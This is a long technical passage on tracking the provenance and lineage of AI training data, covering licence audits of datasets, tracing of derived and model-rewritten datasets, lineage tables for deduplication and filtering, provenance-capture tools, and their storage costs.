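A seed is not always enough to reproduce the order of the data. *Same model, better performance* (2025), a study of benchmarks for DNA models, found that the order in one benchmark depended on the size of the shuffling buffer and the number of processes loading data. A developer can record these settings, but in the system described in *Optimizing High-Throughput Distributed Data Pipelines for Reproducible Deep Learning at Scale* (2026), runs with identical settings still took their batches in different orders, because several loading processes fed a shared queue in whatever order they finished. The engineers made the order repeatable by giving each process its own queue and taking from the queues in turn. A log of what each step received would have recorded the original order without changing it.

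*Zephon* (2026) describes a loader that makes such a log compact. It addresses every sample by dataset, file and position, and produces these addresses in the same order every time.

Donaghy and colleagues wanted outsiders to be able to check any step of their training run on a single computer. With ordinary loaders, changing the number of machines changes the order of the data, so they defined one stream of sequences that depends only on the seed and the lists of data files, then divided it among the machines. The seed for each source includes a hash of the source's name. They used the hash function SHA-256 because Python's built-in hash gives different values in different runs, which would change the stream.

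Their training ran about five times slower than with ordinary optimised software. The slowdown came from making the arithmetic give identical results on different hardware. It did not come from fixing the order of the data, since the ordinary version they compared it with used the same data stream. Identical arithmetic is needed to verify the model's weights, but not to learn which documents it trained on.

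### What replay can and cannot repair

Replaying a step can restore a lost link if the developer still has the input, the exact program and settings, and a record of anything the program decided by chance or timing. An auditor can then fix a missing table, a wrong page range or a lost set of packing lists by running the step again and comparing the hash of the result with the stored one.

A conversion can't be replayed once its input is gone. Nobody can extract the Pokémon table again from a text that lacks it, or restore a photograph from a 224-pixel tensor. The live web is a poor replacement for the stored captures, as the low recovery rate for RefinedGAW's pages showed. Even if every input survives, an order that depended on which process finished first is lost unless someone logged it. If the extractor's version is unknown, an auditor can try several to see if one reproduces the stored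 text, which would be convincing, though failure to find a match proves nothing.

Searching by content can replace some missing links. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that searches all 3.2 billion documents a model trained on for exact runs of words from the model's output. A developer could identify the documents in an unlabelled batch in a similar way, by turning the tokens back into text and searching the JSON records for it. The 1,000 tokens from document 5 would probably match one record or a few copies, but the 24 tokens from document 8 might be a standard opening that thousands of pages share.

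Exact search also fails on edited text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. Each new name interrupts the match, so a long passage breaks into short pieces that many files contain. On passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method on a measure of how high the true source ranked.

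Replay also goes back no further than the files a developer started with. Donaghy and colleagues can rebuild every sequence their model trained on, but they built their corpus from four public datasets and relied on others' cleaning. Their records lead to a document in one of those datasets. Tracing that document to a web page depends on what the dataset's makers kept.

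## Datasets built from other datasets and text rewritten by models

Datasets for post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to follow instructions and reason through problems, are often several steps removed from their original sources, because their makers combine, filter and rewrite one another's work. Suppose a researcher publishes 5,000 biology questions, with a column naming the textbook behind each one. Someone else merges them with forty other datasets. The columns differ, so the compiler keeps only the ones they share, usually an instruction, an optional input and an output, and the textbook names are lost. A third person removes the easy questions and posts the rest under a new name and licence.

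Tracing rows through this chain is not hard in principle, because each step copies or drops whole rows. A column holding the original dataset's name and row number would have survived every step, but nobody needed one to train a model.

### The Data Provenance Initiative's audit

In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023) tried to restore provenance records for the 1,858 datasets in 44 popular fine-tuning collections. They looked for the original source of each dataset's text, its creators and its licence, and followed the dataset through every repackaging they could find.

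Annotators first gathered everything reported about a dataset's licence on GitHub, in papers, on the collection's own pages and on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets. They then looked for a licence that the authors had given to the data itself. A licence for the accompanying code did not count, and a Hugging Face label counted only if the dataset's creator had uploaded it. Finally, they sorted the licences by whether they allow commercial use, require attribution, and require derived works to carry the same terms. If a dataset had several licences, the strictest applied.

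Longpre and colleagues found that over 70% of the licences for popular datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face were listed as "unspecified". Their annotators cut the share from 72% to 30%, so many of these datasets had a licence that was missing from the hosting page. The error rate on hosting sites was over 50%. On Hugging Face, 66% of the licences analysed were shown in the wrong category of use, and the label was often more permissive than the author intended.

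The audit established what authors had declared but did not determine whether they had the right to declare it. Longpre and colleagues note that most developers seem to assume they alone own their datasets, which may be wrong when the content came from elsewhere.

### What later audits found

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, traced datasets to the models trained on them and the applications that use those models. From the 1.9 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025, they kept those with at least one "like", plus their ancestors, which left 152,246. Only 39,942 of these, about a quarter, had a listed training dataset or an ancestor with one. The researchers found 12,514 different dataset names on the model pages but could not match nearly a fifth of them to any dataset.

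Jewitt and colleagues then examined 1,015 datasets and 4,077 models labelled with one of three permissive licences (MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause). These licences allow almost any use, as long as anyone who passes the work on includes the licence text and copyright notice.

| | Datasets | Models | GitHub applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has both licence text and copyright notice | 2.3% | 3.2% | 74.2% |
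| Keeps the notice of the dataset or model it was built from, where that one had both | Not measured | 27.59% | 5.75% |

A licence label can still be correct when the licence text is missing, and anyone can look up the wording of the MIT licence. Losing the copyright notice harms provenance more, because the notice names the rights holder and no standard text can replace it. Jewitt and colleagues add that reuse without the text and notice may not be covered by the licence at all.

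These figures can't show whether matters have improved since 2023, because the earlier audit compared labels with what authors intended, while the later one looked for files that the licences require. Like the later audit, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) and *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) build chains from datasets to software. All three rely on what uploaders enter on Hugging Face, so they miss any undeclared training dataset.

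### Licence laundering and licences on collections

A licence label can also be wrong from the start. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes licence laundering, in which someone, typically not the rights holder, redistributes a copyrighted work under an incorrect licence. The aggregator that labelled the author's essay as free to use with credit did this. Once a compiler copies that label into a dataset, the label looks exactly like one the author chose.

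The Common Pile is an eight-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. To keep out laundered works, Kandpal and colleagues accepted a source only if they were confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence information. This ruled out the research catalogue OpenAlex and a collection of YouTube transcripts, among others. For web pages, they searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons markers. A marker may apply to only one image on a page, so they checked the 1,000 largest domains by hand and kept those where a Creative Commons licence covered all the content.

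A collection's licence can also be mistaken for a licence on its documents. FineWeb and several other large web corpora are released under ODC-By, which covers the collection but not the individual documents. The documents' authors keep their copyright, and a corpus compiler can't license rights they don't hold. A developer who copies "ODC-By" into every document's licence field therefore records terms that don't apply to those documents.

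Even careful sourcing can leave licence information incomplete or out of date. A public-domain government report may quote a book that is still in copyright, and owners can change their licences. Kandpal and colleagues collected their data in late 2024 and warn that the licence information may not match later updates.

Research papers are easier to check individually because many have a DOI, a permanent identifier that several public services index. *Lit2Vec* (Amiri, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) looked up the licences of chemistry papers in Unpaywall, OpenAlex and Crossref. It kept a paper only if at least two services reported the same acceptable licence and the third did not contradict them. Of 963,697 papers, 582,683 (60.4%) passed.

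This rule catches many conflicts that a single label would hide, and an auditor can repeat the check from the stored metadata. But matching answers aren't always independent evidence. Crossref passes on the terms that publishers report, and Unpaywall also collects licences from publishers, so both may repeat the same publisher's mistake. Kandpal and colleagues had rejected the third service, OpenAlex, as a source. For most web pages, including the author's essay, no such service exists.

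### Reconstructing which datasets descend from which

Where compilers have dropped the links between rows, researchers can still try to recover the links between datasets. A team at Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory did this with language models. *OpenDataArena* (2025) started from 70 well-regarded post-training datasets and traced them to a network of 411 datasets with 941 links. *Tracing the Roots* (Li, Shang and colleagues, 2026) started from 83 and reached 430 datasets with 971 links.

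The program in *Tracing the Roots* works through a queue of datasets in four steps:

1. It confirms that the dataset is on Hugging Face and works out a release date.
2. It collects the dataset's description page and the papers, code repositories and blog posts connected with it.
3. Language models read this material and list the datasets that went into the new one, leaving out any mentioned only as tests or comparisons. For each link they store the source, the way the makers used it, a confidence level and the supporting evidence.
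4. Another model merges different names for the same dataset and discards links that lack evidence or whose source is newer than its supposed descendant. The remaining sources join the queue.

People review the links with low confidence. Because the evidence is stored, a user who doubts a link can check it.

Li, Shang and colleagues don't report how many of the links are correct or how many they missed. Reviewing doubtful links doesn't measure this, since a model can assign high confidence to a wrong link. At least one release date in their table is also wrong. It lists FineWeb under September 2021, but Hugging Face released it in 2024, so the fourth step would discard genuine FineWeb sources released between those dates. Tracing a random sample of datasets by hand would give an estimate of both wrong and missed links.

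The network led to redundancy that the researchers could confirm in the data. Fast-Math-R1-SFT, a mathematics dataset, includes OpenR1-Math-220k twice, once directly and once through Light-R1-SFTData. A mathematics problem that arrives by both routes still has only one independent origin, like the scan that Google uploaded three times. The researchers found that 5.30% of the rows in Fast-Math-R1-SFT were redundant, counting rows with identical instruction, input and output. The rate exceeded 1% in 17 of the 83 starting datasets and reached 46.48% in open-instruct-v1.

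Test questions spread in the same way. Two training datasets, DeepScaleR and Big-Math, contain 79.48% and 57.97% of the questions in Omni-MATH, a test of olympiad-level mathematics. A third, Caco-1.3M, does not include Omni-MATH as a direct source, but it draws on both of these datasets and contains 1,672 of the test's 4,406 questions (37.95%). Li, Shang and colleagues report contamination in 19 datasets, but their table of exact matches lists only 15 datasets, which are matched with five tests in 19 dataset-test pairs.

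A link between two datasets doesn't prove that any particular item was copied from one to the other. The network connects TheoremQA, another test, to Open-Platypus, then to OpenHermes-2.5, WebInstructSub and DeepMath-103K. Open-Platypus contains 70.59% of the test's questions and OpenHermes-2.5 contains 62.33%, but the last two datasets do not appear in the table of exact matches. Someone may have filtered the questions out, or a model may have reworded them so that exact matching no longer finds them. Determining which happened would require links between individual rows.

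The method also depends entirely on published documentation. It can't find a source that a dataset's makers left out or concealed, as Li, Shang and colleagues acknowledge. If a dataset is described only as "based on" another, the program guesses how the two are related or records that the new dataset directly includes the old one. Tracing stops at 212 of the 430 datasets. The researchers treat these as original sources, but tracing also stops at any dataset released before 2020 and wherever the documentation names no source. One of the 212 comes from the Magpie series, whose makers generate data by prompting a language model without giving it any source text.

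### Text that keeps little of its source's wording

When a copied text has no record of its origin, an auditor can still look for the source by searching for its wording. Neither this search nor near-duplicate matching works after a model has paraphrased or translated the text. If the model also expands the text, it adds material that was never in the source.

*IndustryLLM* (2026), a technical report by a team at Alibaba, describes a language model for industrial purchasing. The team continued training an existing model on about 100 billion tokens. An estimated 20 billion of these, in more than 40 million texts, had passed through a model that rewrote text, corrected it or wrote questions. The report gives an example of each kind of processing, and each raises a different problem for recording where the data came from.

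In the first example, a model turned an online question-and-answer thread about optical fibre and broadband into an encyclopedia article. The article adds the date of a founding paper, figures for signal loss, and American speed thresholds from 2015 and 2024, none of which were in the thread. A record naming the thread as the source would correctly identify where the topic came from but not the added facts, which the developers say need dated sources of their own.

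The second example is a correction to a passage on why stainless steel resists corrosion. The report describes a reference procedure in which a model quotes the faulty passage exactly, supplies a replacement, and records its reasons and any web pages it consulted. If the developers kept these records, an auditor could tell the original words from the corrected ones. But the procedure actually used also let the model regenerate short documents completely, and the report doesn't establish whether the steel passage was replaced on its own or regenerated with the rest of its document.

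The third is a question about a fibre that lost 16% of its absorption in environmental tests. The limit in the source is a 10% change. A model correctly answered that the fibre fails, but it gave the limit as 5% and attributed this to a series of Chinese industry standards. The developers replaced that answer with one based on the source. Otherwise, the text would have included a plausible citation for an unsupported number, so a citation in generated text can't replace a provenance record.

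### What to store, and what IndustryLLM lacks

An appendix to *IndustryLLM* lists the records that would link rewritten text to its sources, and states which of them are missing:

| Record | Use to an auditor | Status in IndustryLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers of source and output, with the source's date and edition | Find every text made from a withdrawn source | Not established for the three published examples |
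| Exact version of the model | Find the outputs of a faulty version, or attempt a replay | Model names given, such as Qwen3-Max, but not their versions |
| Full prompt | See whether the model could add material | Original prompts not recovered; the published ones are reference versions |
| Generation settings, and rules for retries and rejections | Attempt a replay | Not established for the examples |
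| Selection history | Tell which outputs reached the training set | Number kept by each procedure not available |
| Version and hash of the final list of texts | Confirm that the list has not changed | Not available |

The identifiers matter most because one document can produce several texts that have little wording in common. In the reference procedure, a model chooses up to four suitable genres for each document and writes a separate text in each, so withdrawing one document may mean deleting four texts. The developers also lack a record of whether a rewritten text replaced its source in the corpus or was added alongside it. If it was added, deleting only the rewritten text would leave the source in the corpus.

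"Not available" in the appendix refers to the materials behind the report, and Alibaba may hold fuller logs elsewhere. Still, the developers chose the three examples themselves and could not link them to the training data, so it is doubtful that they could link the other 40 million texts.

Most of this loss was avoidable. The developers needed to store a source identifier and an output identifier for each text. At 36 characters each, these would take about 3 gigabytes for 40 million texts, and a prompt template needs to be stored only once. Developers have to save the links between sources and outputs during the run, because repeating it later may produce different text. Language models usually choose words partly at random, and a provider may withdraw the version that a developer used.

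### Whether the teacher's training data counts as an origin

A model that writes training text for another model is called a teacher. A provenance record can name the teacher and the document it rewrote, but the teacher's wording and any facts it adds also draw on its own training data. This leaves open whether that data should count as an origin too.

One reason to count the teacher's training data as part of a text's origin is that the encyclopedia article includes speed thresholds that were not in the thread and presumably came from that training data. A teacher may also reproduce passages it has memorised, including copyrighted text and test questions. If its training data never counts, a developer could remove an inconvenient origin by having a model restate the text. The Magpie data would have no textual origin, even though it was produced by a model trained on other people's writing.

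Licensing is another reason to identify text written by models. Kandpal and colleagues left out such text because it is not settled whether people may choose any licence for the output of a model trained on unlicensed data. Longpre and colleagues separately marked collections containing output from OpenAI's models. They cite WizardCoder, a model released for commercial use although its training data came from OpenAI under terms that prohibited such use.

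One argument against including a teacher model's training data in the lineage of its outputs is that the record would be of little use. Nobody can yet reliably tell which training documents influenced a given sentence, so a cautious record would have to list the teacher's whole corpus as the origin of every output. Forty million texts would then share the same lineage of trillions of tokens, which would not help anyone tell them apart, and withdrawing a single web page would put all of them in doubt. For many teachers, only the company that trained them has a list of the training data. People also don't usually name everything a human translator has read as a source of the translation.

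Whether a model's output should be treated as generated text depends largely on how much the model adds. Kandpal and colleagues excluded generated text but included transcripts of 1.1 million videos, produced by Whisper, a speech-recognition model that was also trained on other people's data. This distinction is reasonable because a transcript is supposed to contain only what the speaker said. A close translation is more like a transcript, while an article expanded from a forum thread is more like text generated from scratch.

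The origin information needed also depends on the purpose of the audit. An author who withdraws an essay needs the link from the essay to its rewritten versions, not information about the teacher's corpus. Someone checking for test questions or licence restrictions needs to know about the teacher, because either could enter through it. A developer can support both kinds of audit by recording the source document as the direct origin and the teacher's exact version in a separate field, with a link to whatever its maker has disclosed about its training data. If the maker has disclosed nothing, the developer should enter "unknown" there so that nobody mistakes the source document for the only origin.

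## Building transformation steps that keep lineage

Lineage survives only if each program writes it down while it runs. A developer can make sure of that by working in this order:

1. Keep the raw input, or a pointer to a copy that is likely to last.
2. Give each item an identifier as it enters the pipeline, before any program changes it.
3. Make every step write a table that pairs the identifiers of its inputs with those of its outputs.
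4. Log each rejected item, with the reason.
5. Save the code version, settings and random seeds of every run.

Cesarano and Monperrus point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) that what a pipeline records when data arrives limits how far back anyone can trace it later. A supplier may change how it cleans its data, or a crawling service how it removes duplicates, without announcing a new version. If the developer didn't record the state of the source when the data arrived, all the later tables can be correct and still lead back to a source that no longer matches the data. Collection settings matter too, because a crawler that retries failed downloads once instead of three times will collect fewer pages from slow sites, and nothing in the collected pages would show this.

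### Keeping the raw input or a pointer to it

Web crawls are much larger than the text extracted from them. The HPLT project, which builds multilingual corpora, started with 4.5 petabytes of compressed crawl files from the Internet Archive and Common Crawl. Burchell and colleagues report that extraction left 62 terabytes of text, about 1.4% of the original size.

A developer who can't afford a private copy of the crawls can store a pointer to each record instead. HPLT's extraction program saves the path of the WARC file and the record's position inside it, along with the URL, content type and timestamp. With the path and position, someone can fetch one record without searching the archive. The pointer fails if the archive deletes or reorganises its files, but it is safer than relying on the live web. A hash of the raw record, stored beside the pointer, would let the developer check whether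 the archive still holds the same bytes.

HPLT also kept the robots.txt files that the crawlers had captured and later used them to exclude pages that sites had closed to crawlers. An auditor can use these files as dated evidence of a site's instructions.

### Identifiers from the origin and from the text

HPLT computes each document's identifier from the WARC file name, the address and the time of capture. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* computes it from the text alone, using a 64-bit hash. Each design fails where the other works:

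| Event | Identifier from the origin | Identifier from the text |
|---|---|---|
| Two sites publish the same text | Differs, so it hides the duplication | Identical, so it can't distinguish the sites |
| A program removes a footer | Stays the same, so it doesn't reveal the change | Changes, and only a table can link old to new |
| A program splits a page into passages | All passages inherit one identifier unless the program adds a number | Each passage gets a new identifier with no link to the page |
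| Someone renames the archive files | Recomputing it gives a different result | Stays the same |
| A publisher supplies a book on a disk | There is no WARC name or capture time to use | Works as usual |

All five captures of the author's essay would share one identifier in Essential-Web. The pipeline used these identifiers for deduplication, reducing 248.4 billion documents to 91.7 billion. But if she withdraws her site, the developer can't tell from the identifier alone which of the five captures came from it.

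Short hashes have another weakness, which is that two different texts can receive the same one. Among *n* texts, the expected number of such pairs with a 64-bit hash is about

n² / (2 × 2⁶⁴)

For 91.7 billion texts, the formula gives roughly 230 pairs, an estimate that does not come from the paper. A pipeline that treats texts with equal identifiers as duplicates would wrongly delete one text from each pair. The effect on training would be negligible, but an auditor who looked up a deleted text would find an unrelated document. A 128-bit hash, which the Olmo 3 developers used, makes even one such collision extremely unlikely.

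The simplest remedy is to keep both the identifier from the origin, to show which item this is, and the hash of the text, to show which version. HPLT can add its identifier after deduplication and filtering, an apparent exception to the second rule in the list above, because each document keeps its file name, address and time, from which the program can compute the identifier at any point. A serial number assigned that late could not have identified the documents that earlier steps removed.

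### What each table contains

The form of the table depends on how many inputs go into an output, and the reverse:

| Kind of step | Example | Rows | Useful extra columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one | Extracting text, redacting | One per item | Hash of the text before and after |
| Filtering | Dropping short pages | One per input, with a blank output if rejected | Reason |
| Many-to-one | Deduplication | One per input, repeating the survivor's identifier | Whether the texts were identical or only similar |
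| One-to-many | Splitting into passages | One per output, repeating the input's identifier | Start and end positions |
| Many-to-many | Packing documents into sequences | One for each pair of input and output | Positions in both |

A one-to-one step needs no table if the identifier stays the same, but it should still store the new hash. A one-to-many step has to create new identifiers, which is easiest to do by extending the old ones. To find sentences that are translations of each other, HPLT's program first splits documents into sentences and attaches paragraph and sentence identifiers, which stay with the text through the later steps. This let the project publish 380 million sentence pairs along with the documents they came from. Each pair has two parents, an English document and one in another language, so the table needs two rows per pair.

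Tracing an item through several steps means joining their tables, matching the output identifiers of one to the input identifiers of the next. If one table is missing, the trace fails unless that step left the identifiers unchanged. A program should therefore save its output and its table together, and treat a run that produced only one of them as failed.

### A deduplication step that keeps every origin

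Exact deduplication needs only a few extra lines of code to keep lineage. The program below assumes a separate capture table links each identifier to an address, a time and the stated terms.

```
for each group of documents with the same text hash:
    keep = the document with the lowest identifier
    write keep to the output
    for each doc in the group:
        write (doc.id, keep.id, "same text") to the lineage table

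check that the lineage table has as many rows as the input has documents
```

For the essay, the program writes capture 1 to the corpus and five rows to the table:

| Input | Output | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Same text |
| 2 | 1 | Same text |
| 3 | 1 | Same text |
| 4 | 1 | Same text |
| 5 | 1 | Same text |

If the author withdraws her site, the developer looks up her domain in the capture table and finds captures 2 and 4. The lineage table links both to document 1, and shows that captures 1, 3 and 5 also support it. The developer can then check the terms of those three. RefinedGAW keeps much the same information in a summary for each text.

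Choosing the lowest identifier is arbitrary but repeatable. Ettinger and colleagues mention no such rule for Olmo 3, so a second run of that pipeline might keep different copies. The pipeline's two passes of exact deduplication would also need two tables.

Near-duplicates need a different label, such as "similar text", because the removed page never contained the kept page's exact words. The table should also hold the removed text's hash and a pointer to that text, in case the kept page later has to be removed and the developer needs the other version. Storing the matched pairs would also let the developer see that pages A and C were grouped only because both resembled B.

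### Rejected items, settings and seeds

The Olmo 3 developers filtered 252.6 billion web documents down to 38.7 billion and published a count for each filter. Length filters removed 103.4 billion documents, filters for unusual symbols 56.5 billion, and filters for repetition within a document 32.1 billion. With four smaller filters, the counts add up to 216.9 billion, but the collection shrank by only 213.9 billion. The percentages beside the counts suggest that the counts come from a slightly larger starting set. With a log of one row per document, readers could find the cause. The removal rates for Essential-Web are even less certain, because some steps ran in parallel and the developers estimated the rates from a subset.

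The logged reason for rejecting a page may not be the only one. If a page is both too short and full of symbols, the log will show only the filter that ran first. Ettinger and colleagues note that the order of their filters doesn't affect which documents survive, and that running the slow language filter last saves time. However, the order does affect which reason is logged. An author who learns that a program rejected her page as "too short" can't conclude that a longer version would have passed.

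HPLT offers another way to check rejections by publishing its corpus both before (21 terabytes) and after (15 terabytes) its cleaning filters. Anyone can compare the two versions to see what the filters removed, or apply different filters to the unfiltered version.

Settings are easy to misreport when people write them down afterwards. The Olmo 3 paper gives the number of parts in the passage-removal step as 57 in the main text and 56 in the appendix. The program looks for repeated passages only within each part, so an auditor who used the wrong number would get different results. Near-duplicate removal has more settings, since the program compares runs of five tokens to find candidates but runs of three to confirm them, and it uses a separate method for groups of 500 documents or more. A program can save all its settings and the exact version of its code automatically at the start of a run.

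Cesarano and Monperrus propose checking every repeatable step by comparing hashes. Only training, which usually can't be repeated exactly, would then need other kinds of evidence.

### Capturing lineage automatically

Programmers can forget to write a lineage table in every step, so researchers have built libraries that record lineage whenever a program changes a table of data. *In-Memory Indexing and Querying of Provenance in Data Preparation Pipelines* (Belhajjame, Mezrioui and Zhao, 2025) describes one called TensProv, which works with the Python library pandas.

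TensProv represents each step as a binary tensor, an array of 0s and 1s with one dimension for the output and one for each input dataset. For a step with *n* inputs,

T(o, i₁, …, iₙ) = 1

if output record *o* came from records *i₁* to *iₙ*. With one input, the tensor is an ordinary matrix. Suppose a filter receives three records and drops the second:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
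| Output 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The column of zeros marks the rejected record. A step that changes values but keeps every row gives a matrix with 1s down the diagonal. Appending one dataset to another needs two matrices, one for each source. A join, which combines matching rows from two datasets, needs three dimensions. If it matches the second record in the left dataset with the first in the right to make output record 1, then T(1, 2, 1) = 1.

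Almost every entry in TensProv's tensors is 0, so it stores only the positions of the 1s, which amounts to a lineage table. It arranges these positions in a tree so that finding a record takes three lookups instead of a scan of the whole list. It traces a record through the pipeline by following the 1s from one tensor to the next.

TensProv finds the links between input and output rows in two ways. A filter in pandas leaves the row numbers unchanged, so TensProv compares the numbers before and after. A join doesn't preserve them, so TensProv adds a column of identifiers to each input beforehand and reads the identifiers from the result.

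Automatic lineage capture depends on how the library classifies a step. Belhajjame and colleagues classify dropping rows as a filter but have no separate category for deduplication. If the library treats the essay's deduplication as dropping rows, the matrix is (1 0 0 0 0), and the other four captures look as if they were rejected. The complete lineage is (1 1 1 1 1). The tensor can store either matrix, but the developer has to specify which one the library should record.

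For some steps, TensProv also traces individual columns by storing only a short string of bits. For example, 10011 means that a step kept the first, fourth and fifth of five columns. One string covers every row, so the method works only if the step treats all rows alike. It couldn't describe FlightFinder's merge, where the operator's name may come from the investigator in one row and from ASN in the next.

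Some steps, such as filling a blank with the column's average, use the whole dataset to compute one value. The tensor links the filled row only to its own earlier version, although every other row affected the average. For these steps, TensProv keeps the full input so it can repeat the calculation.

### The cost of tracking every value

Belhajjame and colleagues tested TensProv on three pipelines that prepare data for predicting credit risk, reoffending and income. They compared it with a tool by Chapman and colleagues that tracks each value separately by looking at how the data differs before and after each step.

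| Pipeline | Steps | Input records | Memory, TensProv | Memory, tracking every value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 4 | 1,000 | 0.36 MB | 187.38 MB |
| Compas Score | 7 | 7,214 | 3.52 MB | 218.98 MB |
| Census | 5 | 32,561 | 10.44 MB | 4,012.38 MB |

TensProv added less than two seconds to each pipeline, and in two of them it was about 16 and 24 times faster than the other tool. The researchers also tested joins on synthetic data of increasing size. With about 1.1 million records on each side, the other tool needed 3.04 gigabytes to track every value. TensProv needed 6.5 megabytes according to the paper's table and about 29 according to its text, both less than 1% of the other tool's figure. The other tool could not finish the two largest joins. TensProv needed 14.58 megabytes for the largest, which had about 2.5 million records on each side.

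These datasets are tiny compared with a training corpus, and TensProv holds its records in memory for debugging a pipeline during development. An audit years later would need those records on disk. The comparison also measures two designs at once, because the other tool copies the data before and after each step. The comparison is still good evidence that recording links between rows, and working out the columns from the step's description, can save a great deal.

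Efficient code reduces the slowdown from tracking provenance but does not eliminate it. *Fast Capture of Cell-Level Provenance in Numpy* (Zhao and Krishnan, 2025) describes a program that attaches to each number in an array a list of the cells it came from, and joins the lists when two numbers combine. Careful use of memory made this up to 275 times faster than a simple version for operations on single cells. Those operations still ran up to 5 times slower than without tracking, and operations that combine many cells ran up to 44 times slower. On arrays of about 100 million cells, tracking added less than 50 seconds, which Zhao and Krishnan consider acceptable where provenance is crucial.

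Text would take much more storage to track this way. Each entry in their lists takes 12 bytes, so one entry for every byte of Olmo 3's 36.5 terabytes of web text would take about 438 terabytes. A table of start and end positions records the same information in far less space, because neighbouring characters nearly always come from the same source. Tracking every value makes more sense for merged databases such as FlightFinder, where neighbouring fields often have different sources.

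Automatic capture can also stop working when the software around it changes. Belhajjame and colleagues could not run an earlier tool, MLInspect, on a recent version of Python. A pipeline that writes its own tables avoids this problem but requires more work from its programmers.

### Steps that a language model performs

Asking a language model which parts of a document it used produces only a guess made after the event. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, asked three models to list the sentences behind an answer to a question about a supplied text, then checked whether those sentences alone would produce an equivalent answer. The listed sentences did so in 74% of cases for GPT-4o, 65% for GPT-4o mini and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. Newer models may do better.

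Lin and colleagues built BLIP, a tool that tests its guesses about which sentences support a model's answer. It searches for a set of sentences from which the same model gives an equivalent answer, and stops when removing any one sentence would change that answer. This requires about the same resources as asking the original question. Like a witness in a database, the resulting set is sufficient to produce the answer, but other sentences might have been sufficient too, and the model may have drawn on those.

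BLIP would help someone check a date that a model extracted from a long report, but not the speed thresholds that a model added to the broadband article in IndustryLLM's example, because no sentence in the source contained them. For a rewriting step, it is easier and more reliable to have the program write the document's identifier and the prompt and model versions to the table before it sends the request.

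### How much storage the tables need

The table below estimates the storage for Olmo 3's web data. The document counts come from Ettinger and colleagues, and the sizes of the identifiers, addresses and reason codes are assumptions.

| Record | Bytes each | Documents | Total | Share of the final 36.5 TB of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers of the document and its survivor, 16 bytes each | 32 | 38.7 billion | 1.24 TB | 3.4% |
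| Web address | 100 | 38.7 billion | 3.9 TB | 11% |
| Identifier and reason for each document filtered out earlier | 17 | 213.9 billion | 3.6 TB | 10% |

The lineage takes less space than the addresses or the rejection log. An average document in the final corpus is about 3,800 bytes, so a 32-byte row is less than 1% of it, but there are four input documents for each one that remains. The addresses compress well because many share a domain. The rejection log is large because the filters removed so many documents. A developer could leave it out and rerun the filters on a particular page when someone asks, as long as the page and the code still exist. The estimate doesn't include positions for the passages that the last deduplication step removed.

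At an assumed price of $25 per terabyte per month, all three records would cost about $220 a month. The filtering alone cost the Olmo 3 developers about $11,300. Deduplication can also need far larger files than these while it runs. *LSHBloom* (2024) projects that a standard MinHash index for 100 billion documents would take 555 terabytes and its own index 32 terabytes. A table with two 16-byte identifiers for each of those documents would take 3.2 terabytes.

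Cost is therefore a poor reason not to keep document-level lineage. The programmers' time probably costs more than the disks, especially if they have to add tables to a pipeline that already works.

### W3C PROV and existing tools

PROV is a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) for exchanging provenance between systems. It describes entities, such as files; activities, such as the run of a program; and agents, the people, organisations or software responsible. Relations connect them. In simplified notation, a PROV record of the deduplication step might contain:

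```
used(run-14, filtered-documents)
wasGeneratedBy(unique-documents, run-14)
wasGeneratedBy(lineage-table, run-14)
wasDerivedFrom(unique-documents, filtered-documents)
wasAssociatedWith(run-14, data-team)
```

An auditor can learn from this which run produced the corpus and who was responsible, but not which capture of the essay survived. *CompProv Produces Machine Readable Graphs Encoding Microscopic Algebraic Provenance for Reproducible Computation* (2026) describes PROV as a standard for this view of files and activities, and places Meta's internal lineage system at a similar level. Meta's system covers graphs with billions of nodes but, by design, records nothing below the level of a dataset. The paper also describes ReproZip, which traces a program's calls to the operating system and packages the files, libraries and settings it used so that others can rerun it. ReproZip would cover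 much of the fifth item in the procedure.

PROV allows a developer to treat each document as an entity, but 38.7 billion statements written out as text would take several times the space of a binary table. A sensible division is to write one PROV record per run and list the lineage table in it as an output, as in the third line above.

Tools for managing datasets also mostly track whole versions. Cesarano and Monperrus describe DVC and lakeFS, which save fixed snapshots so that developers can record the exact version a training run used. Comparing the snapshots from before and after deduplication would show that captures 2 to 5 had disappeared, but not that capture 1 had replaced them. Cesarano and Monperrus also judge that SLSA and in-toto, two frameworks for signed records of how software was built, can't represent an output with several parents, which deduplication produces. A developer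 could still sign the lineage table itself.

Corpus pipelines already compute most of what a lineage table needs. HPLT has the pointer to the capture. The Olmo 3 pipeline gives every document a text hash and gives all near-duplicates in a group the same identifier. The pipelines still need to save these values for the documents they are about to delete.

### Personal data and raw data that a developer may not keep

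Keeping more records can mean keeping more personal data. HPLT marks the character positions of the personal information it detects and leaves the text unchanged, so users can decide what to redact. But the published corpus still contains that information, and the positions show where it is, so marking suits a restricted internal copy better than a public one.

An identifier computed from an address doesn't hide the address. The file names, addresses and times of Common Crawl's captures are public, so anyone could compute the identifiers for all of them and look for a match. A random identifier can't be matched this way. If somebody has a right to complete deletion, the developer can erase the row that links the random identifier to the address, and the other tables will still join correctly. But nobody can recompute a random identifier if the capture table is lost, so the table needs a backup,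 and the row has to be erased from the backup too.

If European copyright law requires a developer to delete the raw pages, the developer can still use the tables to identify which documents came from a withdrawn site, but can no longer replay the steps. An auditor could replay a sample before the deletion date and keep the results. After that date, a site owner who still had the exact page could supply it, and the developer could run the recorded extractor on it and compare hashes.

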